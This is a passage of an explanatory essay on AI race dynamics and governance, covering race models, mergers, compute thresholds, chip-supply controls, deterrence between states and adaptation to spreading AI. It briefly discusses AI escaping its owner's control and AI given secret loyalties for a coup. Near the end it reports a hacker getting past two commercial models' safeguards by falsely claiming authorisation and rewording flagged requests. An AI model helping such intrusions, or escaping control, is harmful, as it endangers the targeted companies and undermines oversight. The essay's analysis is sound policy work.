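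Bostrom adds that a large enough pool of competitors will probably contain at least one team willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. If each team independently has a 10 per cent chance of being reckless, the chance that at least one of *n* teams is reckless is 1 − 0.9^*n*, which is 19 per cent for two teams, 41 per cent for five and 88 per cent for twenty. This argument doesn't depend on the equilibrium in the 2013 model, where competition pushes identical teams into taking risks. One reckless team out of twenty could cause a disaster even if the other nineteen were careful, and merging those nineteen would hardly help unless the merged project got far enough ahead to pause safely.

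How many teams openness would add to the race depends on who has enough computing power. In 2017, Bostrom described computing power as "fairly widely distributed", including internationally, and thought a single company or small group was more likely to make a crucial algorithmic discovery than to control most of the world's computing power. If so, publishing algorithms would let many people join the race. But when leading systems cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, most people who read about a method cannot use it to build a competing system, and openness adds fewer competitors than Bostrom feared.

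Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques was good as long as it did not reveal too much else. He also thought publishing early might do little harm, because the information would spread before the final stage anyway. Openness also makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI, and preventing such a monopoly was one of the stated reasons for founding OpenAI. But if a developer plans to stop publishing at the critical moment, its openness now is no assurance that it will share advanced AI later.

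The economist Li Gan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about an ideal form of openness in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). In Gan's model, each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on capability research. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all of them. Three racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interest would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance to 6 per cent. If every laboratory published each discovery immediately, they would slow to the same pace without a rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger its research created.

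Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the comparison between cases is more informative than the figures. Gan differs from Bostrom mostly in assuming that laboratories publish everything instantly. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late, that laboratories keep some research private and that foreign rivals read what they publish. Any of these could bring the race back. Gan also assumes that all laboratories have the same preferences, which rules out the reckless outlier that worried Bostrom.

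### Merging and standing aside

Armstrong and colleagues considered mergers the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. In their model, merging five teams into two, with *e* = 1, μ = 1 and no information, would cut the risk from 80 to 50 per cent. The real benefit might be larger, because former rivals would have less reason for enmity and a merged team could combine its members' abilities to build a longer lead. The model includes neither effect, since it holds enmity fixed and draws every team's capability from the same range.

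In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made a promise that would have a similar effect. It worried that late-stage development might become a race without time for adequate precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

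If the leader in a three-team race were such a project, OpenAI's withdrawal would leave two contenders and strengthen the one in front. In the no-information case with *e* = 1 and μ = 1, the risk would fall from 67 to 50 per cent even without the extra strength. But the Charter leaves OpenAI to judge whether another project is safe enough and close enough, and a company that has spent years competing with a rival may find it hard to judge it fairly. The clause also provides no protection against a careless leader, the case where a race would be most dangerous. Until the clause took effect, OpenAI intended to stay at the cutting edge, which would add a competitor to the race.

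OpenAI later described the promise more loosely. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* called it a clause about assisting other organisations to advance safety instead of racing with them. *Our principles* (2026), by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, does not repeat it. Altman warns against a future in which a few companies control superintelligence, and expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. That would be a joint pause in which no developer commits to stop competing. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* also noted a change of focus since the Charter. OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026, so it has not openly withdrawn the promise.

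### Should the West have a single project?

A government could go further and merge all the leading Western projects, or close all but one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concluded that such centralisation was "probably net bad", but stressed that this conclusion was uncertain.

Forethought, a research organisation, agrees that a single project would reduce racing within the West, but doubts it would do so by much. Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also gives companies reasons to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

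A merger that removed four domestic rivals could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling computing power might give the United States a longer lead and hence more time to pause. But China might respond by centralising its own efforts and trying harder to steal American models. Bureaucracy might also slow the American project, and if the government had justified it as a way to beat China, a pause at the critical moment would be hard to defend politically.

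Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. A single project would have no domestic rival with both the expertise and the incentive to expose its abuses, and no competitive need to sell its best systems to the public. It would probably work more closely with the president than any one of several companies could. With only one project, a small group might find it easier to give the AI secret loyalties and use it in a coup. Contracts and oversight could limit these dangers, but a powerful project could later ignore them, while it would still have to contend with a competitor.

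Forethought also does not accept that the market will produce a single project anyway. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. A government could also limit how far a leading project gets ahead, for example by requiring it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model.

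Critics replied that Forethought had left out the simplest argument for having fewer projects. They compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are safe AIs and others are dangerous ones. If one dangerous AI can do irreparable harm and the safe ones cannot stop it, each extra project makes such harm more likely. The calculation is the same as for reckless teams. If each draw has a 10 per cent chance of producing a dangerous AI, five independent draws have a 41 per cent chance of producing at least one.

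But the draws need not be independent. If every developer uses similar training methods, the same flaw may appear in all of their systems or in none, so five projects may be only slightly riskier than one. A single project also draws many times if it trains one model after another, and each draw might be riskier if the project is hurrying to beat China. The urn argument is strongest where developers differ greatly in care or method, and where a dangerous AI has a large advantage over those defending against it.

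Another critic pointed out that people could run a dictatorship using AI only if they could still control the AI. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how likely they are to lose control. Forethought's writers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, lower than many others in the field, and conceded that a higher estimate could reverse their conclusion. They suggested a compromise in which a central project does only pre-training and safety tests, then shares models nearly as good as its best with several companies that adapt and sell them. This would ease the concern about concentrated power only if the companies received the models promptly.

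### When more rivals reduce recklessness

Even in theory, fewer competitors can mean more risk. In the model in economist Mattias Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), development is safest with one developer and most dangerous with two, and each additional rival beyond two makes every developer more careful.

Each of *N* players chooses a number *x*, which measures how loosely it restricts its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown level they cause a catastrophe for everybody. If there is no catastrophe, a player's chance of winning the prize is its *x*^α divided by the sum of everyone's *x*^α, so a higher α makes strength matter more. The winner gets π and the losers get 0. If there is a catastrophe, every player gets −1.

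When all players start level, slightly loosening its safety precautions raises a player's chance of winning in proportion to (*N* − 1)/*N*², which is 0.25 with two players, 0.16 with five and 0.09 with ten. The gain shrinks because a small improvement is less likely to beat many rivals. The player's loss from a catastrophe hardly changes with the number of rivals, since, in Polborn's phrase, "dead is dead". A player with more rivals therefore has less incentive to loosen its precautions.

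In a numerical example where risk rises in proportion to *x*, Polborn derives this probability of catastrophe:

1/(1 + *N*(*N* + π)/((*N* − 1)απ))

With a small prize (π = 0.1) and a contest that strongly favours the strongest player (α = 30), the formula gives 42 per cent for two players, 32 for five and 21 for ten. But the formula covers only slight changes in restrictions. In a crowded contest, a player may gain by loosening them a lot. If that is also ruled out, the figures for five and ten players rise to about 38 and 34 per cent. Two players is still the worst case, but adding rivals helps much less.

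The crucial assumption is that one player's recklessness endangers that player even when someone else wins the prize. In Armstrong's model, a team's carelessness matters only if the team wins. Putting that rule into Polborn's example, and leaving everything else alone, changes *N* + π in the formula to 1 + π and reverses the pattern:

| Number of players | Polborn's formula | Large changes also ruled out | Only the winner's recklessness counts |
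|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 42% | 58% |
| 5 | 32% | 38% | 69% |
| 10 | 21% | 34% | 71% |

Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that only the winning team's precautions matter is more realistic if the first superintelligence determines the outcome. Polborn's is more realistic if several companies release powerful systems at about the same time and any of them could cause a pandemic.

Even then, the model favours large numbers in ways that the real world may not. All the players face the same unknown threshold, as in the urn argument with perfectly correlated draws, so a tenth developer with the same restrictions as the other nine adds no danger of its own. Polborn also finds that the level of recklessness depends only on the player that most wants to win, and keeps that player's eagerness fixed while adding others. A real newcomer might be more eager than anyone already in the race. Total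 recklessness by everyone is also always an equilibrium, and the encouraging results concern the safest equilibrium.

Gan's model shows how much the first of these points matters. In the main version, the risk of catastrophe rises from 53 per cent with two laboratories to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. This version assumes that, at a given pace of work, extra laboratories do not add to the total hazard. If each laboratory instead brings a fixed hazard of its own, newcomers can make the others slow down, much as in Polborn's model. The total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five laboratories, because a catastrophe can start in more places.

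Polborn's later paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), is less favourable to competition. It studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the industry towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. As Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

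The same paper finds that adding a cautious public project can make development safer in some circumstances. Private firms may respond to a careful rival by slowing down, so the new project's caution can outweigh the effect of having one more competitor.

Two competitors will not necessarily race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can each speed up or pause at any moment. When the hazard is low and the firms start level, they cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown. At intermediate hazards, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so the outcome may depend on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster progress in safety research favours pacing, so governments could try to speed up that research as well as influence the number of firms.

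### Which competitors count

This view depends on a version of the frontier claim, that few serious contenders are near the front while the dangerous work is going on. A contender is serious if it could overtake the leader in the time that proper precautions would take. If precautions take six months, a developer three months behind puts pressure on the leader, but one two years behind puts very little pressure on it. If they take three years, both developers put pressure on the leader. The number of serious contenders therefore depends on how long precautions take, so a ranking of today's best models is not enough to determine it.

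Mergers and promises to stand aside also depend on the number of projects staying low afterward. A high cost of entry would help keep it low, as would a lead long enough to discourage newcomers. Otherwise, if two large companies merged and then paused, a third might have time to catch up.

Having few projects at the front does not show who can train or deploy a dangerous system later. Armstrong's model leaves out later developers because it ends when the first team finishes. That may be a fair place to stop if the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, but otherwise careless developers may still reach the danger level.

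## The view that a few developers or chip suppliers can be regulated

A government that cannot keep the number of AI developers low might still control what they do. It could write rules for the companies with the best systems, limit the training runs anyone may carry out, or threaten to sabotage a foreign project that went too far. All three rely on the control claim, but each works through a different small group of actors.

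Rules for frontier developers apply to a handful of companies and assume that the dangerous models belong to them. Limits on training are enforced through chip suppliers and data centres, so they can work with any number of developers, as long as dangerous training needs a large cluster of chips that inspectors can find. Deterrence relies on rival states and requires few enough projects for each state to see and disrupt the other's.

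### How a compute threshold works

Legislators can use a compute threshold to identify the largest models before anyone knows what they can do. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the developer must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report incidents.

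The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set the American threshold ten times higher, requiring developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the oversight in a 2026 order as voluntary.

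An H100, an Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power, performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If a training run gets 40 per cent of that from each chip, *n* chips working for *d* days perform about 3.5 × 10^19 × *n* × *d* operations. Ten thousand H100s would cross the European threshold in about a month and the former American one in nine or ten months.

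A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, but cannot test the model until it exists. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says that laws use compute thresholds mainly because they make it easy to identify models in advance, though imperfectly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes them as an initial filter that selects models for closer study.

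This kind of filter relies on the unstated assumption that models below the compute threshold are not dangerous. Specialised tools like AlphaFold need far less compute than leading language models, so a dangerous biological model could fall well below the threshold. The United States tried to address this with a lower threshold for biological models, but officials had to guess which kinds of small model would be dangerous.

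European law provides for models wrongly placed on either side of the threshold, though not equally well. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a developer above the threshold can contest the presumption with evidence about its model's capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. But a developer above the threshold has to notify the Commission, while the Commission must find a dangerous model below it on its own or wait for a warning from its scientific panel.

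The law is also somewhat unclear about whether its standard is fixed or moving. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which "a handful of companies" were developing at the time. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary so that it reflects the state of the art.

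Suppose a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP can help someone make a biological weapon, and the leading models later use 10^27. Raising the regulatory threshold to 10^26 would keep the number of regulated companies manageable, but it would also exempt the developer of the smaller model, which would be just as dangerous as before. Leaving the threshold unchanged would keep that model regulated, but the number of companies to supervise would grow, as the forecasts by Kumar and Manning suggest.

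Rules for frontier developers therefore fit best when the leading models have just reached the danger level, before developers behind the frontier can also train models that dangerous.

### Barnett's plan for limiting training

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute considers a much stricter use of thresholds in *The Closing Window* (2026), where he asks whether governments could still stop dangerous AI development if they later decided they had to. The plan he examines is based on *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty he wrote with Scher, Abecassis and other colleagues.

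Under the plan, a coalition led by the United States and China would first locate existing AI chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections, whistleblowers and espionage. It would also track each new chip from the factory to its destination.

The coalition would then consolidate the chips in monitored data centres. Nobody could keep a cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) anywhere else. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might show whether the chips were training a model or only running one. If rival states did not trust these checks, they could switch the chips off and let each other's inspectors confirm it.

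With the chips monitored, the coalition could enforce a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban would prevent anyone from repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, which Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares this limit with those in three other proposals for a ban, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27, so the highest limits are a thousand times the lowest.

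The limit on unmonitored clusters helps enforce the ban because, at the rate assumed above, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. They could reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, so small experiments would remain possible.

Finally, governments would restrict research that could undermine the ban. This includes research on training a single model across many distant clusters, and research that makes AI more capable in general, because better algorithms would let people train a dangerous model with less compute. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need such restrictions. Governments could enforce them by keeping track of AI researchers and interviewing them regularly. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a secret programme that recruited them might attract attention. But monitoring researchers would not help much once AI systems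 could do the research themselves.

Scher and colleagues state the control claim unusually clearly. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce a ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two countries must therefore restrain everyone else, and Scher and colleagues expect them to do so through their influence, shared benefits and, where necessary, sanctions or suppression of other projects. This is a prediction, since no such coalition exists, and they acknowledge that the political will to form one is also missing.

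### Why the plan targets training

Barnett would start by banning the training of dangerous models, rather than their use, because training takes more hardware. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but running it may take only a few. Inspectors trying to prevent its use would therefore have to watch very small clusters as well as the largest data centres.

Deleting the model afterwards would not solve the problem, because its developer could not prove that no copies remained. An honest government could destroy every copy it knew of and still fail to convince a rival. Barnett notes that the weights of leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Developers also make many copies during training, because they run the same weights on many chips and save intermediate versions.

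The regime is therefore much less burdensome if it starts before anyone has trained a dangerous model. People could then keep using existing systems, and inspectors would need to check only that nobody was training a forbidden one. If a dangerous model already existed, inspectors would also have to recognise forbidden uses, such as weapons design, or make sure that chips ran only approved models.

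Barnett uses "catastrophically dangerous" to cover models that could cause a catastrophe directly, models that could substantially help to build such a system, and models that someone could modify to do either. A model that is harmless in itself but very good at AI research would count, because it could find more efficient algorithms on a small, unmonitored cluster. This definition sets the danger level well below superintelligence and gives governments less time to act than if only the final system mattered.

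The argument for controlling training first is strong as long as this difference in hardware lasts. It would weaken if models became dangerous only when they ran for a long time on many chips. Some newer models improve when they have more computing power to work through a problem. If running a model to a dangerous result required a large cluster, inspectors already watching large clusters might catch it.

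### Many developers, few suppliers

The number of developers matters less to this plan than to frontier regulation, because nearly all developers depend on the same supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, describe how few companies it relies on. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use.

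If the number of companies able to afford a dangerous training run rose from 3 to 300, a regulator that inspected developers would have a hundred times as many to visit, while one that tracked chips would still start with the same five suppliers. The chip regulator might not have many more data centres to watch either, if the newcomers rented computing power from existing ones. Barnett therefore suggests restricting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and giving them access over the internet instead.

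Controlling the chip supply also works when dangerous models need less compute. Inspectors can follow every chip from the factory whether a violation takes 100,000 of them or 100. A thief would need to divert fewer chips, but there is no particular number below which the method stops working. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that in the worst case governments could halt production, because so few factories make the chips.

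None of this helps to find chips that have already left the factory. The research organisation Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think records would identify the owners of most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A chip's location may be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15 per cent of the total, although Epoch AI did not try to cover smaller sites.

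Large hidden clusters are much easier to find than small ones. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need rows of cooling towers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A thousand can use the kind of cooling equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets, and a hundred fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore put the practical limit for detection at around 10,000 H100s, or higher if the owner is trying to hide the cluster. Intelligence agencies may do better than the program in this public test.

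That limit is uncomfortably high for the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. A thousand H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about a month, so a cluster too small for satellites to identify reliably could break the ban. The treaty would have to rely mainly on sales records, informants and control of new chips, and it would work better if governments began keeping sales records before many more chips were sold.

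Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether these measures are technically feasible. Control is possible because there are few suppliers, but the suppliers' governments would have to agree to it, and halting production would be ruinous for the firms and their customers. China and the United States would also need to let each other inspect sensitive sites. Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under them despite deep mistrust.

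### What would end control through chips

Barnett says a training threshold can work only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters and the models people can train below the threshold are not dangerous. Four developments could make one or both conditions false or irrelevant.

| Development | Effect | What governments could still try | Barnett's view of reversing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient algorithms | Smaller clusters can train a dangerous model | Lower the threshold and restrict research | Almost impossible |
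| Distributed training | Many small clusters can do the work of a large one | Limit the memory or size of unmonitored clusters and look for suspicious network traffic | Difficult |
| Dispersed hardware | Inspectors cannot find enough of the chips | Fight smuggling and require chips to report their location | Difficult |
| Released weights | People can run a dangerous model without training it | Monitor even very small clusters | Almost impossible |

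More efficient algorithms act like a countdown. If a dangerous model takes *C* operations to train today, and progress divides that number by *r* each year, the model falls below a threshold *L* after

log(*C*/*L*) / log(*r*) years

Barnett cites estimates of *r* that range from 3 to 60. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP today and the threshold is 10^25. The compute needed for that model would fall below the threshold in about two years at the lowest rate and in less than seven months at the highest. This range is too wide to plan around, but even two years is much shorter than the decades that Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last. This is why their treaty restricts research as well as hardware.

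Distributed training could defeat the cap on small clusters even if the total compute required did not fall. A hundred groups, each within the limit with 16 H100s, would have 1,600 between them. If they could work together without losing efficiency, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days. Training would take longer in practice because long-distance connections are much slower than those inside a data centre, but companies and smaller research groups keep publishing ways to reduce the traffic between clusters.

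Chips could be dispersed through ordinary sales as well as smuggling. A government that expected a treaty might also stockpile chips before the treaty took effect, or refuse to count those in military data centres. Even with most AI chips in a few large sites, the regime would fail if the rest were enough for a dangerous training run.

These developments make one another worse. A hidden stock of chips too small for a dangerous training run this year may be large enough after two years of better algorithms. Anyone using released weights would bypass the training threshold altogether.

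Barnett cannot say when governments would lose control, and argues that they should act early because there may be no clear warning. By itself, that argument could justify almost any restriction at any time. It is more persuasive for the modest measures Barnett recommends now, such as tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them, than it would be for an immediate ban. Those measures would also help a government that wanted only to inspect large training runs.

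### Deterrence between states

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to restrain one another even without a treaty. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded.

A state that had superintelligence to itself might develop weapons that overcame every rival's defences, including nuclear ones. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger as well. They therefore have a reason to attack the project whether or not they expect its builders to keep control. They could covertly interfere with training runs, then physically attack data centres if that failed. Knowing this, a state would hesitate to try to build superintelligence.

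MAIM is only loosely comparable to nuclear deterrence, because nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM depends on acting first. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) suggest that the clearest line for states to draw is fully autonomous AI research, in which a large fleet of AIs designs the next generation without people. They argue that frontier projects are easy targets at present because their huge, hot data centres are hard to put underground, their security is lax, and other states could cut off their hardware supplies for months or years.

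Deterrence requires that there be only a few projects to watch and strike, but any number of states could be capable of striking them, since a country with no advanced AI of its own could still be good at sabotage. Deterrence also doesn't deal with terrorists, who may have no data centre to threaten. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore combine it with efforts to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, and they compare controlling AI chips to controlling enriched uranium.

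The most serious criticism, made by Jason Ross Arnold in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), is that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a new algorithm. American officials were surprised in January 2025 when DeepSeek released a strong model that needed much less hardware than its American rivals. Research is also spread across at least a dozen American laboratories and several more in allied countries, and a breakthrough could come faster than an intelligence agency could confirm it. A state might therefore fail to notice a real bid for dominance, or start a conflict over an ordinary cloud computing project.

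Invented figures show how bad the second problem could be. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a rival is making a secret bid, and that an intelligence agency would detect a real bid 90 per cent of the time but raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. When the alarm sounds, the chance that it is correct is

0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15 per cent

A cautious government would wait for more evidence. A government that thought waiting might mean permanent defeat could attack anyway.

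Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They also expect autonomous research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond, and they want states to make their projects easier to inspect. The first point is fair, but it does not show that deterrence would work, since rivals who cannot tell what is happening would not know when to carry out their threats. The proposal for inspection is a stronger reply, but states that agreed to it would have taken a large step towards the kind of verification that Barnett's plan requires.

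The number of targets is another difficulty. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Destroying a few might interrupt one project but might not stop a national effort that could move to other sites.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three steps, each conditional on the ones before. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, 60 per cent that China would then attack and delay American AI by at least six months, and 60 per cent that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent, which Delaney treats as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. But the second step already includes the delay, so his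 figures imply a 42 per cent chance of slowing AI by that much. The 25 per cent figure is the chance that this happens and the United States also backs down instead of escalating.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes that deterrence is probably better at buying time than at stopping AI permanently. It warns that deterrence would become dangerously unstable if projects grew so resistant to sabotage that only missile attacks could stop them. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that security would have to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for a rival state to see the project and disrupt it.

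Some proposals for making AI competition safer would remove that weakness. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI infrastructure more resilient, and Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of it. A country that followed this advice would have less to fear from a first strike, but foreign inspectors would find its chips harder to count.

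## The view that advanced AI will spread and plans must allow for it

The plans described so far keep competitors, large clusters of chips or dangerous models scarce. Other writers expect this scarcity to end, or want it to, and ask how people could live safely when many groups have powerful AI. These writers differ over how much of the "few projects" assumption they give up.

### Musk's case for many AIs

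Elon Musk made an early version of the argument in 2015, when he and Sam Altman announced OpenAI. In an interview that Bostrom later quoted, Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". He argued that if everyone had AI, no small group could use it to dominate the rest. Altman wanted AI to be freely available and feared "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human", according to an extract from the interview in *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay on the Future of Life Institute's website.

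Musk recommended that AI spread, while most later writers in this group only predict that it will. His recommendation makes sense as an answer to tyranny, but it offers less protection against an AI that escapes its owner's control. Bostrom considers the hope that many AIs of similar strength would restrain a rogue one, and objects that developers who share code may build AIs with the same flaw. The AIs meant to restrain the rogue might then fail in the same way, and openness would have made this more likely.

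### Toner's case for preparing before a capability spreads

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling which AI systems people build and who gets them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They urged governments to work on adaptation as well, by which they mean reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread.

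Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, developed this into a case against relying on nonproliferation, the effort to keep dangerous AI from spreading. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she accepts that advanced AI could help terrorists release a pathogen or attack a power grid, that some will try, and that society is not ready. But she rejects the conclusion that only a strict and lasting nonproliferation regime can prevent catastrophe. She mainly criticizes the part of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's strategy that relies on tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models to stop terrorists.

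Her reason is that the first developer to reach a capability pays the most for it. As the cost falls, a government trying to keep that capability from terrorists must watch smaller and smaller clusters. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could begin with enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She writes that an AI task that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

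Developers who have fallen behind may speed this up by publishing their models. In the game-theoretic model of Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, each developer cares about its position relative to its strongest rival. If everyone else keeps their models closed, developer *i* gains by publishing when

δ_*i* > max_*j*(*d_j* + Δ_*ij*) − max_*j* *d_j*

Here δ_*i* is the progress *i* gets from outside contributors, *d_j* is the position of rival *j*, and Δ_*ij* is what that rival learns from *i*'s model. Suppose the leader is at 100 and a follower is at 60. If publication brings the follower 5 points and the leader 2, the gap shrinks from 40 to 37. The formula leaves out revenue and danger, but it gives a reason to expect weaker developers to release models even while the leaders keep theirs closed.

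Toner calls the time before a capability spreads an adaptation buffer. It begins when people can see clearly what attackers will soon be able to do, which may be before any model can do it:

buffer = date of wide access − date of clear warning

If tests warn of a dangerous model four months before it appears, and an equivalent that anyone can download follows seven months after it, defenders have eleven months to prepare. They would have seventeen if developers were persuaded to delay the downloadable version by six months, or if better tests gave warning six months earlier. Toner supports both measures. She thought this buffer had already begun by early 2025 for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to doing so.

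She suggests using the time to help operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their systems, to build the newest models' abilities into defensive software, to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and to stockpile protective equipment. She offers the list as a sketch because she is not an expert in either field.

Toner can therefore accept that few developers are at the frontier. She thinks export controls could limit how many actors can build the largest clusters, though they are useless against someone with eight GPUs in a basement. But she rejects the training claim as a lasting basis for preventing misuse. She also excludes AI takeover from her argument, because people's long experience of adapting to dangerous tools does not include machines more capable than themselves. She doubts that adaptation would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years.

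Much of this dispute is about how long restrictions should last. Toner has found that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two and expect AI to advance so fast that a longer delay won't matter. She has little objection to that, but she does object to a regime meant to last indefinitely, which would have to become more intrusive every year to achieve the same result.

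### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI will change society roughly as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and that governments should reject nonproliferation in favour of resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it.

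Narayanan and Kapoor's practical argument resembles Toner's. Knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread, the cost is small for a state, and criminals can ignore licensing rules. But they also think restriction does harm even when it works. If many applications rely on the same few models, an attacker who finds a flaw in one model can exploit it in every application that uses it, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that relies on capable models staying scarce may also neglect its other defences, leaving it exposed to a single leak or a cheaper training method. They would therefore have reservations about a strategy based on few developers even if the number stayed low.

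They are just as sceptical of safeguards inside models, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. A persuasive email may be marketing or an attempt to steal a password. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a case that supports their view. A hacker of modest skill used two leading commercial models to break into at least 14 companies, telling the models that the targets had authorised the work. Over more than 1,000 sessions, one model flagged a single violation of its rules and the other flagged nine. The hacker reworded those requests and carried on.

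Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences placed where attackers have to act. Against fraudulent email, these include filters, browser warnings and staff training. Against biological weapons, suppliers can screen orders for genetic material. Such measures work whether the attacker used a closed model, an open one or no model at all.

Most of the measures they recommend, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help however AI develops. They acknowledge that others, including open release of models, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course is fairly easy with a subsidy or a competition policy, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published.

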